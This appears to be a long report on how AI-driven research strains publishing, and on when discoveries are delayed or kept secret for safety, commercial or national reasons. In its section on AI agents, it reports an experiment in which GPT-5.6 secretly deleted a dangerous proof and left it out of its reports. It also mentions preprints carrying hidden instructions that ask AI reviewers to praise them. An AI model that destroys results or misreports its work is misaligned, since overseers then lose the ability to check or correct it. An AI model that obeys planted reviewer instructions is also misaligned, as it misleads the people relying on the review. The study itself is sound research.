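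According to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), the preprint server arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions doubled in about eight years, then nearly doubled again in two. The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

Since 1 October, each person may submit up to two papers a month and have up to three under consideration at a time. Rejected papers count towards the limit (Avasthi, 2026). The server calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation. In late 2025, it began requiring review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review elsewhere first.

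Avasthi objects that the limit ties the pace of science to how much time moderators have. Someone who works with AI agents may now get from one question to the next in days. The limit would barely affect most scientists, who write far fewer than 24 papers a year, but it would matter a lot for automated research. If OpenAI had written a separate paper for each of the 290 theorems it released with Lean code in October, one employee would need 12 years to post them all. A large company could spread the papers over many employees or use its own website, but an independent researcher could only use their own website.

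Conferences are under similar pressure. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) describes reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that received about 50% more submissions than expected. At least 12 of the 42 papers in his pile were low-quality and relied heavily on AI. If his pile grew in line with submissions, it would otherwise have held 28 papers, so these 12 could explain most of the increase. Half of them were obviously bad. The others were harder to spot, and one got positive scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but not the empty proofs further on. Another came from a group who admitted that they had never read it. They wanted to see whether AI-written work could get past human referees, and planned to train their system on the referees' comments.

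SODA required authors to disclose AI use, but Kretschmer says the rule was too vague to be useful and that authors who broke it were rarely disciplined. He wants detailed disclosure to be mandatory. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, announced that in 2026 it would reject papers whose authors hid extensive AI use. Neither rule reduces the work of reading papers whose authors comply.

Formal proof could reduce that work in mathematics and parts of computer science. A conference could require a Lean proof with any AI-generated theorem, and a computer would reject the empty proofs that fooled SODA's experts. Referees would still have to check the formal statement and decide whether the theorem is interesting.

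AI can also help review papers that have no formal proof, as it did with Masullo's attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. In 2025 the AI-detection company Pangram Labs estimated that AI had written about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR 2026. But authors can try to manipulate an automated reviewer. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* reported that 17 preprints contained hidden instructions for AI systems to review them favourably. AI also seems better at finding errors than at judging importance, given its poor results on TASTE.

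The volume of AI papers is therefore a better argument against promising each one a human reader than against publishing them. A server can store a million theorems cheaply, and a mathematician who needs one can search for it and check its proof. Experimental results are harder to check, because neither Lean nor an AI reviewer can confirm from a paper that an experiment happened as described. Scientists will still need to decide which experiments are worth repeating.

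## The case for delaying or withholding dangerous discoveries

The arguments for open publication depend on what other people do with a result, and although most will check it or build on it, a few might use it to hurt people. The main reason to delay a result that might be dangerous is that a discoverer who waits can still publish later, but nobody can take back a published paper. This reason is stronger when the possible harm is worse.

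### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes several ways true information can be dangerous. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, or even the news that something is possible, from which a capable reader can work out the details. An *attention hazard* can come from facts that are already public. An attacker has many ways to do harm and doesn't know which would work best, so experts who publicly discuss the most worrying one save the attacker a long search.

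Redaction protects against some hazards better than others. An editor who cuts the methods from a paper removes data, but readers still learn that the result is possible. Secrecy can also draw attention to what it hides. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

Bostrom thinks the best response to dangerous information is often to do nothing rather than keep it secret, because the benefits of knowledge may far outweigh the harm. Another option is to put less effort into looking for certain discoveries. Suppose secrecy can never keep a country more than one generation of weapons ahead of its rival. If the country invents new generations faster, its lead stays the same and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner. Similarly, if an AI company's rivals are always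 six months behind, each dangerous discovery it makes early may also reach them early.

### Why automated research makes the problem harder

Automated research could produce dangerous findings much more often. Suppose that one finding in 10,000 is seriously dangerous. A laboratory that makes 20 findings a year would produce a dangerous one about every 500 years. A company whose AI agents make 200 a day would produce about seven a year. If an expert needed an hour to assess each finding, the company would need 25 experts working eight hours every day to assess them all.

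The speed of AI discovery matters most in fields where nobody has to run an experiment. In biology, the need for laboratory testing slows attackers as well as scientists, because a dangerous idea is only a hypothesis until someone tests it. An attack on software or encryption, however, can be ready to use as soon as someone finds it.

Fewer organizations will also have the discoveries if making them requires AI models that companies use only internally. A few companies can agree to keep a discovery secret more easily than hundreds of laboratories can. But fewer people will then know enough to object if a company misjudges a danger, or if it calls a result dangerous to keep it from a competitor.

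### Delay until a defence is ready

A delay ends on a set date or when something happens, such as the release of a software fix. Whether this gives defenders enough time depends on how long other people take to find the same thing. If rediscovery follows the same constant-rate formula as the race between laboratories, a result has these chances of staying unknown:

| Average time to independent rediscovery | Still unknown to others after 3 months | After 1 year | After 5 years |
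|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 22% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| 6 months | 61% | 14% | Less than 0.01% |
| 2 years | 88% | 61% | 8% |
| 10 years | 98% | 90% | 61% |

A three-month delay is a reasonable bet unless rediscovery is very quick, but five years of secrecy will probably fail unless the discovery is unusually hard to reproduce independently. The real chances of keeping a discovery secret are lower than the table shows, because it leaves out leaks and theft. The rate of rediscovery will also rise if AI models keep improving.

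Secrecy without end has a further weakness. Without a deadline like Project Zero's, a software company can leave a flaw in place for years.

Some dangers have no defence that could be developed during a delay. A delay can then only allow time for something else, such as an international agreement, or keep a weapon from an enemy until a war is over. Physicists faced this kind of danger in 1939.

### The physicists' silence on nuclear fission

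The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear weapons in 1933, soon after he fled from the Nazis to England. He realised that if a particle could break up an atomic nucleus and release two more particles, these could break up further nuclei in a chain reaction of enormous power. He patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. After scientists discovered in late 1938 that neutrons can split uranium, he proposed that physicists outside the dictatorships share their results privately instead of publishing them.

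In early 1939, physicists did not yet know whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history, recounts that Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on 2 February, saying he might send a cable if American physicists agreed on secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French team assumed that he had dropped the idea. In March it reported in print that fission does release neutrons.

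Enrico Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues at Columbia University had independently found the same thing. Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy had been "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he thought it was cautious to assume a chain reaction would work, while Fermi thought it was cautious to play down the possibility. But when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him, Fermi agreed to ask *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. Under the plan, researchers would still send their papers to journals, which would record the date and delay printing, so nobody would lose credit for being first. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, and a group in Washington promised to withhold future papers.

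Joliot refused because he believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A news report had wrongly suggested that an American group had already announced the main result. In April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

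A second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, worked better. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, made the same request. German scientists later measured the absorption wrongly and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. Weart thinks publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Others think the secrecy mattered less, because one German physicist traced the error to impurities in the carbon, and the army apparently thought purer carbon would cost too much.

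The secrecy still depended on people recognising what was dangerous. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a discovery that was a step towards plutonium, without seeing its connection to a bomb. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors, without government involvement, to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee cleared the harmless papers for publication and withheld the others, which Breit expected to be published eventually with their original dates. Germany's advance through France helped the plan, because scientists who would have objected six months earlier now felt almost at war.

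The physicists' censorship also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin about it. The physics did not stay secret for long after the war either. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a technical history of the bomb project. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how physicists in Pennsylvania who were not experts on the topics then used this history and prewar papers to teach themselves how reactors and bombs worked. The censorship delayed the spread of a few key facts by several years at most, but during the war even a short delay could have mattered.

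### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. The teams wanted to understand how natural viruses might become more dangerous. Critics feared that an accident or an attack with such a virus could start a pandemic.

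In late 2011 the NSABB, a US government advisory board on biosecurity, recommended that *Nature* and *Science* publish both papers with large parts removed. According to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*, only selected scientists would have received the full details. The journals agreed in principle, but Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that they first wanted the government to develop a mechanism for sharing those details. No system was ready for choosing which of the world's flu researchers could see them and preventing those researchers from passing them on. Meanwhile, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, paused experiments of this kind.

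In March 2012, after further scientific review and revision, the board reversed its position. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). Kawaoka said that new data on how the virus was evolving in the wild had clarified the threat. Both papers had appeared by June (CIDRAP, *DURC policy in flux in the wake of published H5N1 studies*).

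The delay lasted about half a year and covered only the details, because Fouchier had already described the main result at a conference. Nobody has publicly linked an outbreak or attack to the papers since. But even if publication had raised the yearly chance of a disaster by one in 1,000, there would most likely have been no disaster so far, and publishing could still have been a bad decision.

Science News (2012) argued that anyone skilled enough to make such a virus could do so without the papers, and that the virus would be an unwieldy weapon. The first point may be weaker today. King cites evidence that general-purpose AI systems can now give detailed laboratory instructions and help with failed experiments, so people might need less existing skill to misuse a paper.

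The dispute also showed that safety review should start before a manuscript is finished, because by then the authors, reviewers and editors all know the result. A US policy issued in March 2012 directed funders to look for such risks in the projects they funded, while they could still change an experiment or plan how to report it.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it released only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August, and in November it released the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

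By then, two recent master's graduates of Brown University had trained their own model of the same size and released it in August. They valued the computing time at about $50,000. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers thought the company had exaggerated the danger for publicity.

The nine-month delay gave researchers some time to study how to detect AI-written text, and the public probably lost little by it. However, OpenAI had described its method in a paper, so others needed mostly money to copy the model. GPT-2 is also a model rather than a discovery, and the feared harm was much smaller than a pandemic. The case is therefore good evidence about how quickly others can copy an AI system, but weak evidence about how to handle a result that could kill many people.

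OpenAI decided on its own to stage the release of a model in 2019. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that in June the company first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, this time at the US government's request, and planned a general release within weeks.

### Data and findings in biology today

Current proposals for biology would mostly control who can do dangerous things. King recommends that developers test AI systems for hazardous abilities before release and give only verified users access to the riskiest ones. Suppliers of genetic material would screen their orders, and a person would have to authorise any high-risk experiment. Only one of his measures, "proportionate controls" on releasing exceptionally dangerous procedural information, directly concerns publication. He opposes restrictions on whole fields of science, which would also block the medical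 research that protects people.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of what they release. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, a genome model it published in 2025. This lowers the risk, but someone with the right data and enough skill might train the missing knowledge back into an open model. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a test of hazardous knowledge whose creators removed sensitive content before publishing it, so that others could measure the danger without learning how to cause harm.

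For findings, the closest current equivalent to the practice in software security comes from a team led by Microsoft. In 2023 its researchers found that AI-designed proteins could get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. They privately told suppliers and government officials, and helped develop a fix that closed most of the gap. They published the finding in *Science* in October 2025, but left the sensitive data and code with an independent organisation that decides who may see them. The bird flu papers had no such system. The Microsoft team's approach worked partly because the problem could be fixed by a few suppliers and software developers.

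### The unilateralist's curse

When several groups hold the same dangerous result, the most optimistic one may release it even if the others withhold it. Suppose ten laboratories have the result and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to release. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten withhold it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 65%.

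*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that actions any one member of a group can take alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, happen more often than they should, even if everyone cares only about the common good. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the person who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the first laboratory to publish tends to be the one that most underestimated the danger.

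As a remedy, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) proposes a principle that discourages people from acting alone. For example, the ten laboratories could agree to publish only if at least six of them were in favour, which would reduce the chance of a wrongful release from 65% to about one in 7,000. Fermi, unlike Joliot, followed such a principle when he accepted a majority decision that he disliked.

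The improvement depends on the laboratories' mistakes being independent. If all ten laboratories relied on the same AI model to judge the danger, they might all be wrong together, and the chance of a wrongful release would be about 10% under either rule. A vote also requires a laboratory to find out who else has the result, which may mean revealing it to people who don't have it.

A rule that gives every laboratory a veto creates the opposite problem. Suppose the result is safe and would help doctors treat a disease, but all ten laboratories must agree before anyone publishes it. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 65%. If only one company knows about a discovery, it has a veto even without such a rule. If it wrongly decides that a new way to design drugs is too dangerous, patients may wait years for the treatments, and nobody can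 overrule the company because nobody else knows about the discovery.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rejects the idea that acting without wider consent is usually harmful. For example, a whistleblower who reveals a danger that everyone else at a company has agreed to hide is acting alone. This view is compatible with the mathematics of the curse, which shows that people will act alone too often, but not that most of these actions are bad. The curse is therefore a much stronger reason for caution when a mistake could kill many people than when it would embarrass a company.

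### AI agents that find something dangerous

In automated research, an AI agent may be the first to decide whether to report a finding. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) studied this decision in an experiment, published in November as *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*. They told four models to act as an autonomous research agent that had made and verified a discovery no human could make in a lifetime. The agent had to send a progress report to an organisation and could send no other message. They also told the models that the reports often leak to the military.

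The experimenters tried eight main findings in each of three fields: mathematics, biology and physics. Five of the eight were dual-use, meaning that people could use them for good or harm. Each main finding appeared with two or three others, which stayed the same within a field. The experimenters never described any finding as dangerous in the prompt. In one version, they wrote only that the agent had proved and verified a fast method for factoring large numbers. The model had to infer that such a method would break much of today's encryption.

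When told about the leaks, GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of the episodes, it deleted the result and didn't report it. In one mathematics episode, it destroyed the only copy of the factoring proof, read through the routine files and then reported only the ordinary findings. The other models, OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rarely deleted the finding, and when they did, they always said so in the report.

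The scenario was invented, and it removed most of the alternatives a real agent would have, such as warning a trusted person in private or asking for advice. Since no human could repeat the discovery, deletion looked like a permanent solution, but in reality another company's AI might find the same result within months. The models may also have recognised the situation as a test, and they lost nothing by deleting a proof that existed only as a line in a prompt. So the percentages are not estimates of how often AI agents hide real discoveries. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* warns more generally that tests of a model alone are not valid evidence about the safety of a complete research system built around it.

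The differences between models are more informative, because all four got the same scenario. Two of them came from the same company, so the behaviour seems to depend on how each model is trained, and developers can probably change it. A developer might well want an agent to keep a dangerous result out of a report that will leak. But if the agent secretly deletes a proof, nobody can prepare a defence or check whether the agent was right about the danger. Szilard left his withheld paper with a journal, where other people knew it existed and could release it later.

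### Four questions that divide the two views

Supporters of openness and supporters of secrecy can agree on everything above and still disagree about a particular discovery, partly because they disagree about how soon others would find it. At least two groups detected the neutrons from fission within weeks of each other, so silence about that fact alone could not have lasted. A result that needs a company's best internal model might stay unknown until rivals have a model as good, perhaps six months later. A company can test whether a result needs its best model by giving the problem to older or public models. If they solve it too, the company has little time before others find the result, and it should use that time to warn defenders.

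They may also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more. Publication is easier to justify for a software flaw, which a company can often fix within days, than for a dangerous biological virus. Details that help attackers today may help only defenders once everyone has installed the fix. The lattice cryptography results of November 2026 raise the same question for encryption, which people can replace only slowly.

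The case for withholding a discovery also depends on *whether secrets hold*. If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak within a year is about 10% with ten people and 63% with 100. AI could make secrets easier to keep, because a discovery that once needed a large team may now need only a few people and an AI agent. But a thief who copied an internal model might be able to repeat all of its discoveries. A secret can also stop protecting anyone without ever leaking, as happened when academics rediscovered Cocks's encryption method, which GCHQ had kept secret.

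The last question is who can check the decision. Bostrom, who takes the dangers of information seriously, also warns that secrecy breeds corruption and that restrictions on information have often served special interests. Outsiders can't tell whether a company is withholding a discovery for safety or for profit, so a company seeking profit can use safety as an excuse. The bird flu board at least had members who could disagree, and it published its vote. A company could let a similar panel see what it withholds and set a date for reconsidering each case. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the result, a short code computed from the document, which would later prove that the company had the document by that date without revealing its contents. Supporters of openness would still object that the panel sees only what the company chooses to show it, and supporters of secrecy would object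 that the panel could leak the discovery.

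## Secrecy for commercial or national advantage

A company may also hide a discovery that endangers nobody, because the discovery is worth more while rivals don't have it. Governments sometimes want secrecy for a similar reason. How much a company gains by hiding a discovery depends on how easily others could copy it and whether the company would notice the copying. A new drug is very different from a new way to train AI in both respects.

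### Why companies patent drugs

A drug company can't hide its product for long. Regulators examine the molecule before anyone may sell it, and a chemist who buys the pills can work out what is in them. A patent therefore reveals little that rivals wouldn't soon learn anyway. Copying is also easy to detect, because a rival has to sell the same molecule openly. If the company files its patent ten years before approval, it has about ten years of the 20-year term left to recover the cost of the trials, and US law can restore up to five of the lost years.

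US law also protects drugs that have no patent. For five years after approving a new active ingredient, the regulator generally won't approve a copy that relies on the original company's trials. This protection doesn't require a human inventor, so it could cover a drug that an AI system conceived on its own. Five years may be too short to recover the cost of the largest trials, but the protection gives companies less reason to hide the AI's role.

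Publishing too early can keep a drug from patients. Only new inventions can be patented, and in Europe even the inventor's own earlier paper usually counts against an application. If an AI company published a million promising molecules, other companies might be unable to patent them and unwilling to pay for trials. Quinn (2026), in *The Patent Disclosure Trap*, warns that AI could weaken the economic foundation of drug discovery even as it helps to find new medicines. AI could also make patents less useful to their owners. Keller (2026), in *Every Patent Is a Spy Report*, calls patent filings the world's largest open-source intelligence database, and a rival could ask an AI system to read a patent and design a similar molecule that the patent doesn't cover.

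A drug patent must explain how to make and use the molecule, but it doesn't have to explain how the company found it. A company can therefore patent a drug and keep secret the AI model it used to find it.

### Why companies hide training methods

A rival can use a patented training method unseen inside its own data centre, because customers see only the finished model's answers. To win a patent case, the owner would usually need evidence from the rival's private code, and the patent would already have disclosed the method to the rival. US patents also take about two years to obtain, and by then a better method may exist.

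The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has become a cautionary tale about publishing research. Google published it in 2017 and patented parts of it. But nobody has paid Google for it, according to the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla in a Chinese news report by 许 (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*.

A simple calculation shows what secrecy could be worth. Suppose rivals obtain a company's method at a constant rate of *r* per month, and something better replaces it at a rate of *u* per month. The company has the method to itself for an average of 1/(*r* + *u*) months. The table assumes that, on average, a replacement takes 12 months and rivals need one month to copy a published method.

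| Average time to independent rediscovery | Sole use if secret | Sole use if published | Gain from secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.7 months | 0.9 months | 0.8 months |
| 6 months | 4.0 months | 0.9 months | 3.1 months |
| 2 years | 8.0 months | 0.9 months | 7.1 months |

If a month of sole use of a discovery is worth $20 million to a company and others take six months to rediscover it, secrecy is worth about $62 million more than publication. The company should publish only if it expects to gain more than that from acclaim, new recruits and improvements by outsiders.

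Competitors can quickly rediscover a method that a company keeps secret. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, without explaining in detail how it had trained it. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests, and published its training method. DeepSeek was behind the leaders, so it had less to lose by publishing and could attract more attention by doing so.

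Companies lose less by publishing theorems, because nobody earns much from being the only one who knows a fact about prime numbers. OpenAI would also have earned little by keeping its matrix multiplication method secret, but if the method had halved the cost of training a model, the company would have had a good reason not to publish it. The results that companies publish may therefore be unrepresentative of what their AI has found.

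### The companies' reasons and the critics' reply

In 2024 Anthropic said that it published all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons (Albergotti, 2024, *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*). Its chief executive explains why it publishes the safety work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that other companies can adopt published safety methods and that detailed risk analyses help the public oversee AI. He adds that responsible practices attract talented staff, which puts pressure on competitors to match them. These reasons apply even to a company that cares about winning, but they don't extend to methods that only make models more capable.

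Critics reply that the companies benefited from other people's openness. Josh Albrecht, then chief technology officer of the AI start-up Imbue, told Albergotti that the most successful AI companies were building on work from Google or universities. Companies are also poor judges of what others could do with their discoveries. IBM conceived a simpler type of computer processor, called RISC, in 1975 but set it aside because the company had no business use for it. Researchers at Berkeley heard about the idea five years later and developed it with government money. Practically every smartphone now has a RISC processor. If IBM had kept the idea secret, Berkeley would have had to think of it independently.

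Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that either policy solves the safety problem. She told 许 that AI research could speed up the development of harmful models whether companies publish it or keep it secret. A company that withholds a training method can still use it to train its own models.

### How large laboratories came to publish less

For about a decade, technology companies attracted academics by promising higher pay and the freedom to publish. Their papers helped university researchers, who trained the companies' next hires. As late as 2020, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data.

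ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made the commercial value of such research obvious. In March 2023 OpenAI left the model's size, data and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Google revealed little about how its Gemini models worked. When Albergotti asked the chief executive of a major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the executive "looked at me like I was crazy." Meta was the main exception at the time.

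The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. If competitors would take about six months to rediscover a result, publishing it after the embargo tells them little they wouldn't have found anyway, and the researchers still get to publish.

### The study of 317 AI companies

John Ioannidis, a Stanford scientist who studies how research works, and his colleagues measured how much AI start-ups contribute to the scientific literature. Their preprint, *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups* (2026), covers all 317 AI "unicorns", or private companies valued above $1 billion, that existed at any point from 1998 to 2025. In 2015, Ioannidis was the first to question in print the lack of peer-reviewed research from Theranos, a blood-testing start-up that turned out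 to be a fraud.

The team searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints. As 许 explains, they counted a paper only if a company researcher was its first or corresponding author, the positions usually held by whoever did or led the work. This left 1,389 peer-reviewed papers and 688 preprints. More than half of the companies had none. The top 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received almost 40%. But only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the standard. In 2025 the companies together produced about one in 1,000 of the world's AI papers.

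Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, objects that the count leaves out much of what companies release. Many start-ups announce their work in blog posts and technical reports and share the code or data directly, rather than wait for peer review. Ghosh thinks the important question is whether outsiders get enough code, data or model weights (the model's parameters) to check the work and build on it.

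The objection is a good one. A count of papers would miss the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis, which anyone can check, but include a preprint that promoted a product without revealing how it worked. The definition of a unicorn also excludes public companies such as Google and Meta, which have published a great deal of AI research. Many of the 317 companies probably sell products built on other people's models and do little research they could publish.

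The study is therefore strong evidence that most AI start-ups don't take part in ordinary scientific publishing, but weak evidence about how much they hide. A better study would sample the companies' scientific claims and count how many an outsider could test. Being testable by outsiders matters most for claims about health. Healthcare Dive quotes researchers who studied health start-ups and concluded that showing data to investors or regulators in confidence "cannot replace more open scrutiny by the scientific community."

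### AlphaFold 3's delayed code

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs, published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 3 could also predict how proteins fit together with other molecules, including potential drugs, which made it much more valuable to a drug company.

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code with the paper. For AlphaFold 3, it gave readers only a written outline of the program and a website where they could run a limited number of predictions a day but couldn't test new drug molecules of their own. In a letter of protest, more than 1,000 signatories said that one of the paper's reviewers had repeatedly asked for the code and never received it. DeepMind promised to release the code within six months and did so in November. Academics could also request the model's weights for non-commercial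 use.

By then other groups had built similar models from the published description, so the delay gave Isomorphic only a short period without competitors. Its licence to use the original model commercially remained an advantage.

The AlphaFold 3 model was itself the discovery. Biologists have to run it to find out how a new molecule fits a protein, whereas mathematicians can use a theorem without the AI that proved it.

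### Models that never leave the company

Anthropic and OpenAI might soon share even less than DeepMind did. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The report draws on more than two dozen sources. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

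OpenAI told Axios it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Neither company announced a policy of keeping its best models internal.

If they adopted one, outsiders would see results but could not rerun the system that produced them. They could still check a formal proof or test a proposed drug, but they couldn't measure how often the model fails. If a company tried 1,000 problems and published ten solutions, readers might think the success rate was much higher than 1%. Scientists in other fields also couldn't put their own questions to the model unless the company offered a service for them. Mills mentions that companies could sell access through products for science or mathematics without releasing the underlying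 model. Like the AlphaFold 3 website, such a service would let people use the model only in the ways the company chose.

So far the gap between internal and public models has been modest. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a chart from METR's study of Anthropic to compare them day by day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models were ahead by about five points on average, or about two months of progress at the recent pace of about 29 points a year. The true lead may have been longer, because the chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, and some employees may have had it earlier.

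Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and released models to grow even without safety concerns. Before a release, a company has to build safeguards, prepare its cloud partners and train the model for tasks such as designing slides, which takes effort away from building the next model. Each release might also provoke a public reaction if it threatens more jobs. The revenue from today's models may also look small next to the profit from reaching superintelligence first.

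Patel proposes that no company may use a model to develop its successor until the model has been available to the public for at least 90 days. He argues that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous inside a data centre, helping to build the next one. Under this rule, a company could still use an unreleased model to prove theorems or design drugs. Patel would also let the public version refuse to do advanced AI research, so outsiders couldn't necessarily use it to repeat a discovery about training. The rule would narrow the gap between companies and outsiders in most sciences, but less so in AI research, where companies have the most reason to be secretive.

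Independent evaluators inside the companies could repeat some of the work instead. Anthropic already has them, but they mainly assess risks rather than check discoveries. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, says in Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, that the companies can't be fully trusted to report on the safety of their own models, which is a reason to want such evaluators. Amodei has conceded part of the point about Anthropic's own risk reports, writing in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

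### Secrecy orders and nuclear secrets

Governments can impose secrecy on discoveries that companies want to publish or sell. The US patent office, for example, shows sensitive applications to defence agencies and issues a secrecy order if one of them concludes that disclosure would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. More than 6,000 orders were in force in 2024. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device. The government withdrew it within months, after protests.

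Patent secrecy orders depend on someone applying for a patent. They can't stop a mathematician from posting a theorem, because theorems don't go through the patent office. A company that keeps a method as a trade secret also avoids review. AI could make these orders less effective, since the owner of an invention with no human inventor has little reason to apply for a patent.

The Atomic Energy Act reaches further. In the government's view, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in private. An AI system that worked out such a design in a company's data centre would presumably produce a government secret. A design for a virus or a way to break encryption would not fall under the act. The act is also hard to enforce. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the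 case after a newspaper printed similar information.

### The rule that protects fundamental research

US policy otherwise favours openness. Under a directive that President Reagan signed in 1985, the results of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government should classify the work. Fundamental research means basic or applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. US export rules similarly exclude fundamental research, including research at companies if the researchers are free to publish it and intend to do so.

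The export-control exclusion protects people who want to publish but doesn't require anyone to publish. A company that keeps its research proprietary can lose that protection, and then even explaining a controlled technology to a foreign employee in California can count as an export. This gives companies a legal reason to publish work in controlled fields, although it may matter little compared with the commercial value of keeping a training method secret.

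### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already made public in papers or open-source releases is exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

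The draft export controls could apply to an unpublished training method that a Chinese company wanted to share with a foreign partner. They couldn't make a method secret again after DeepSeek had described it in a paper. Their effect on new open-source releases is less certain, because these would still need a license, though the process would be simplified. The controls apply to AI technology itself, so they presumably wouldn't cover a theorem or drug that someone discovered with a Chinese model.

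### US measures in 2026

Most of the year's US measures concerned AI models. In September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In mid-October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration had not published its separate framework for AI models and that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors. But safeguards on how a company uses a model leave open whether it must publish what the model finds.

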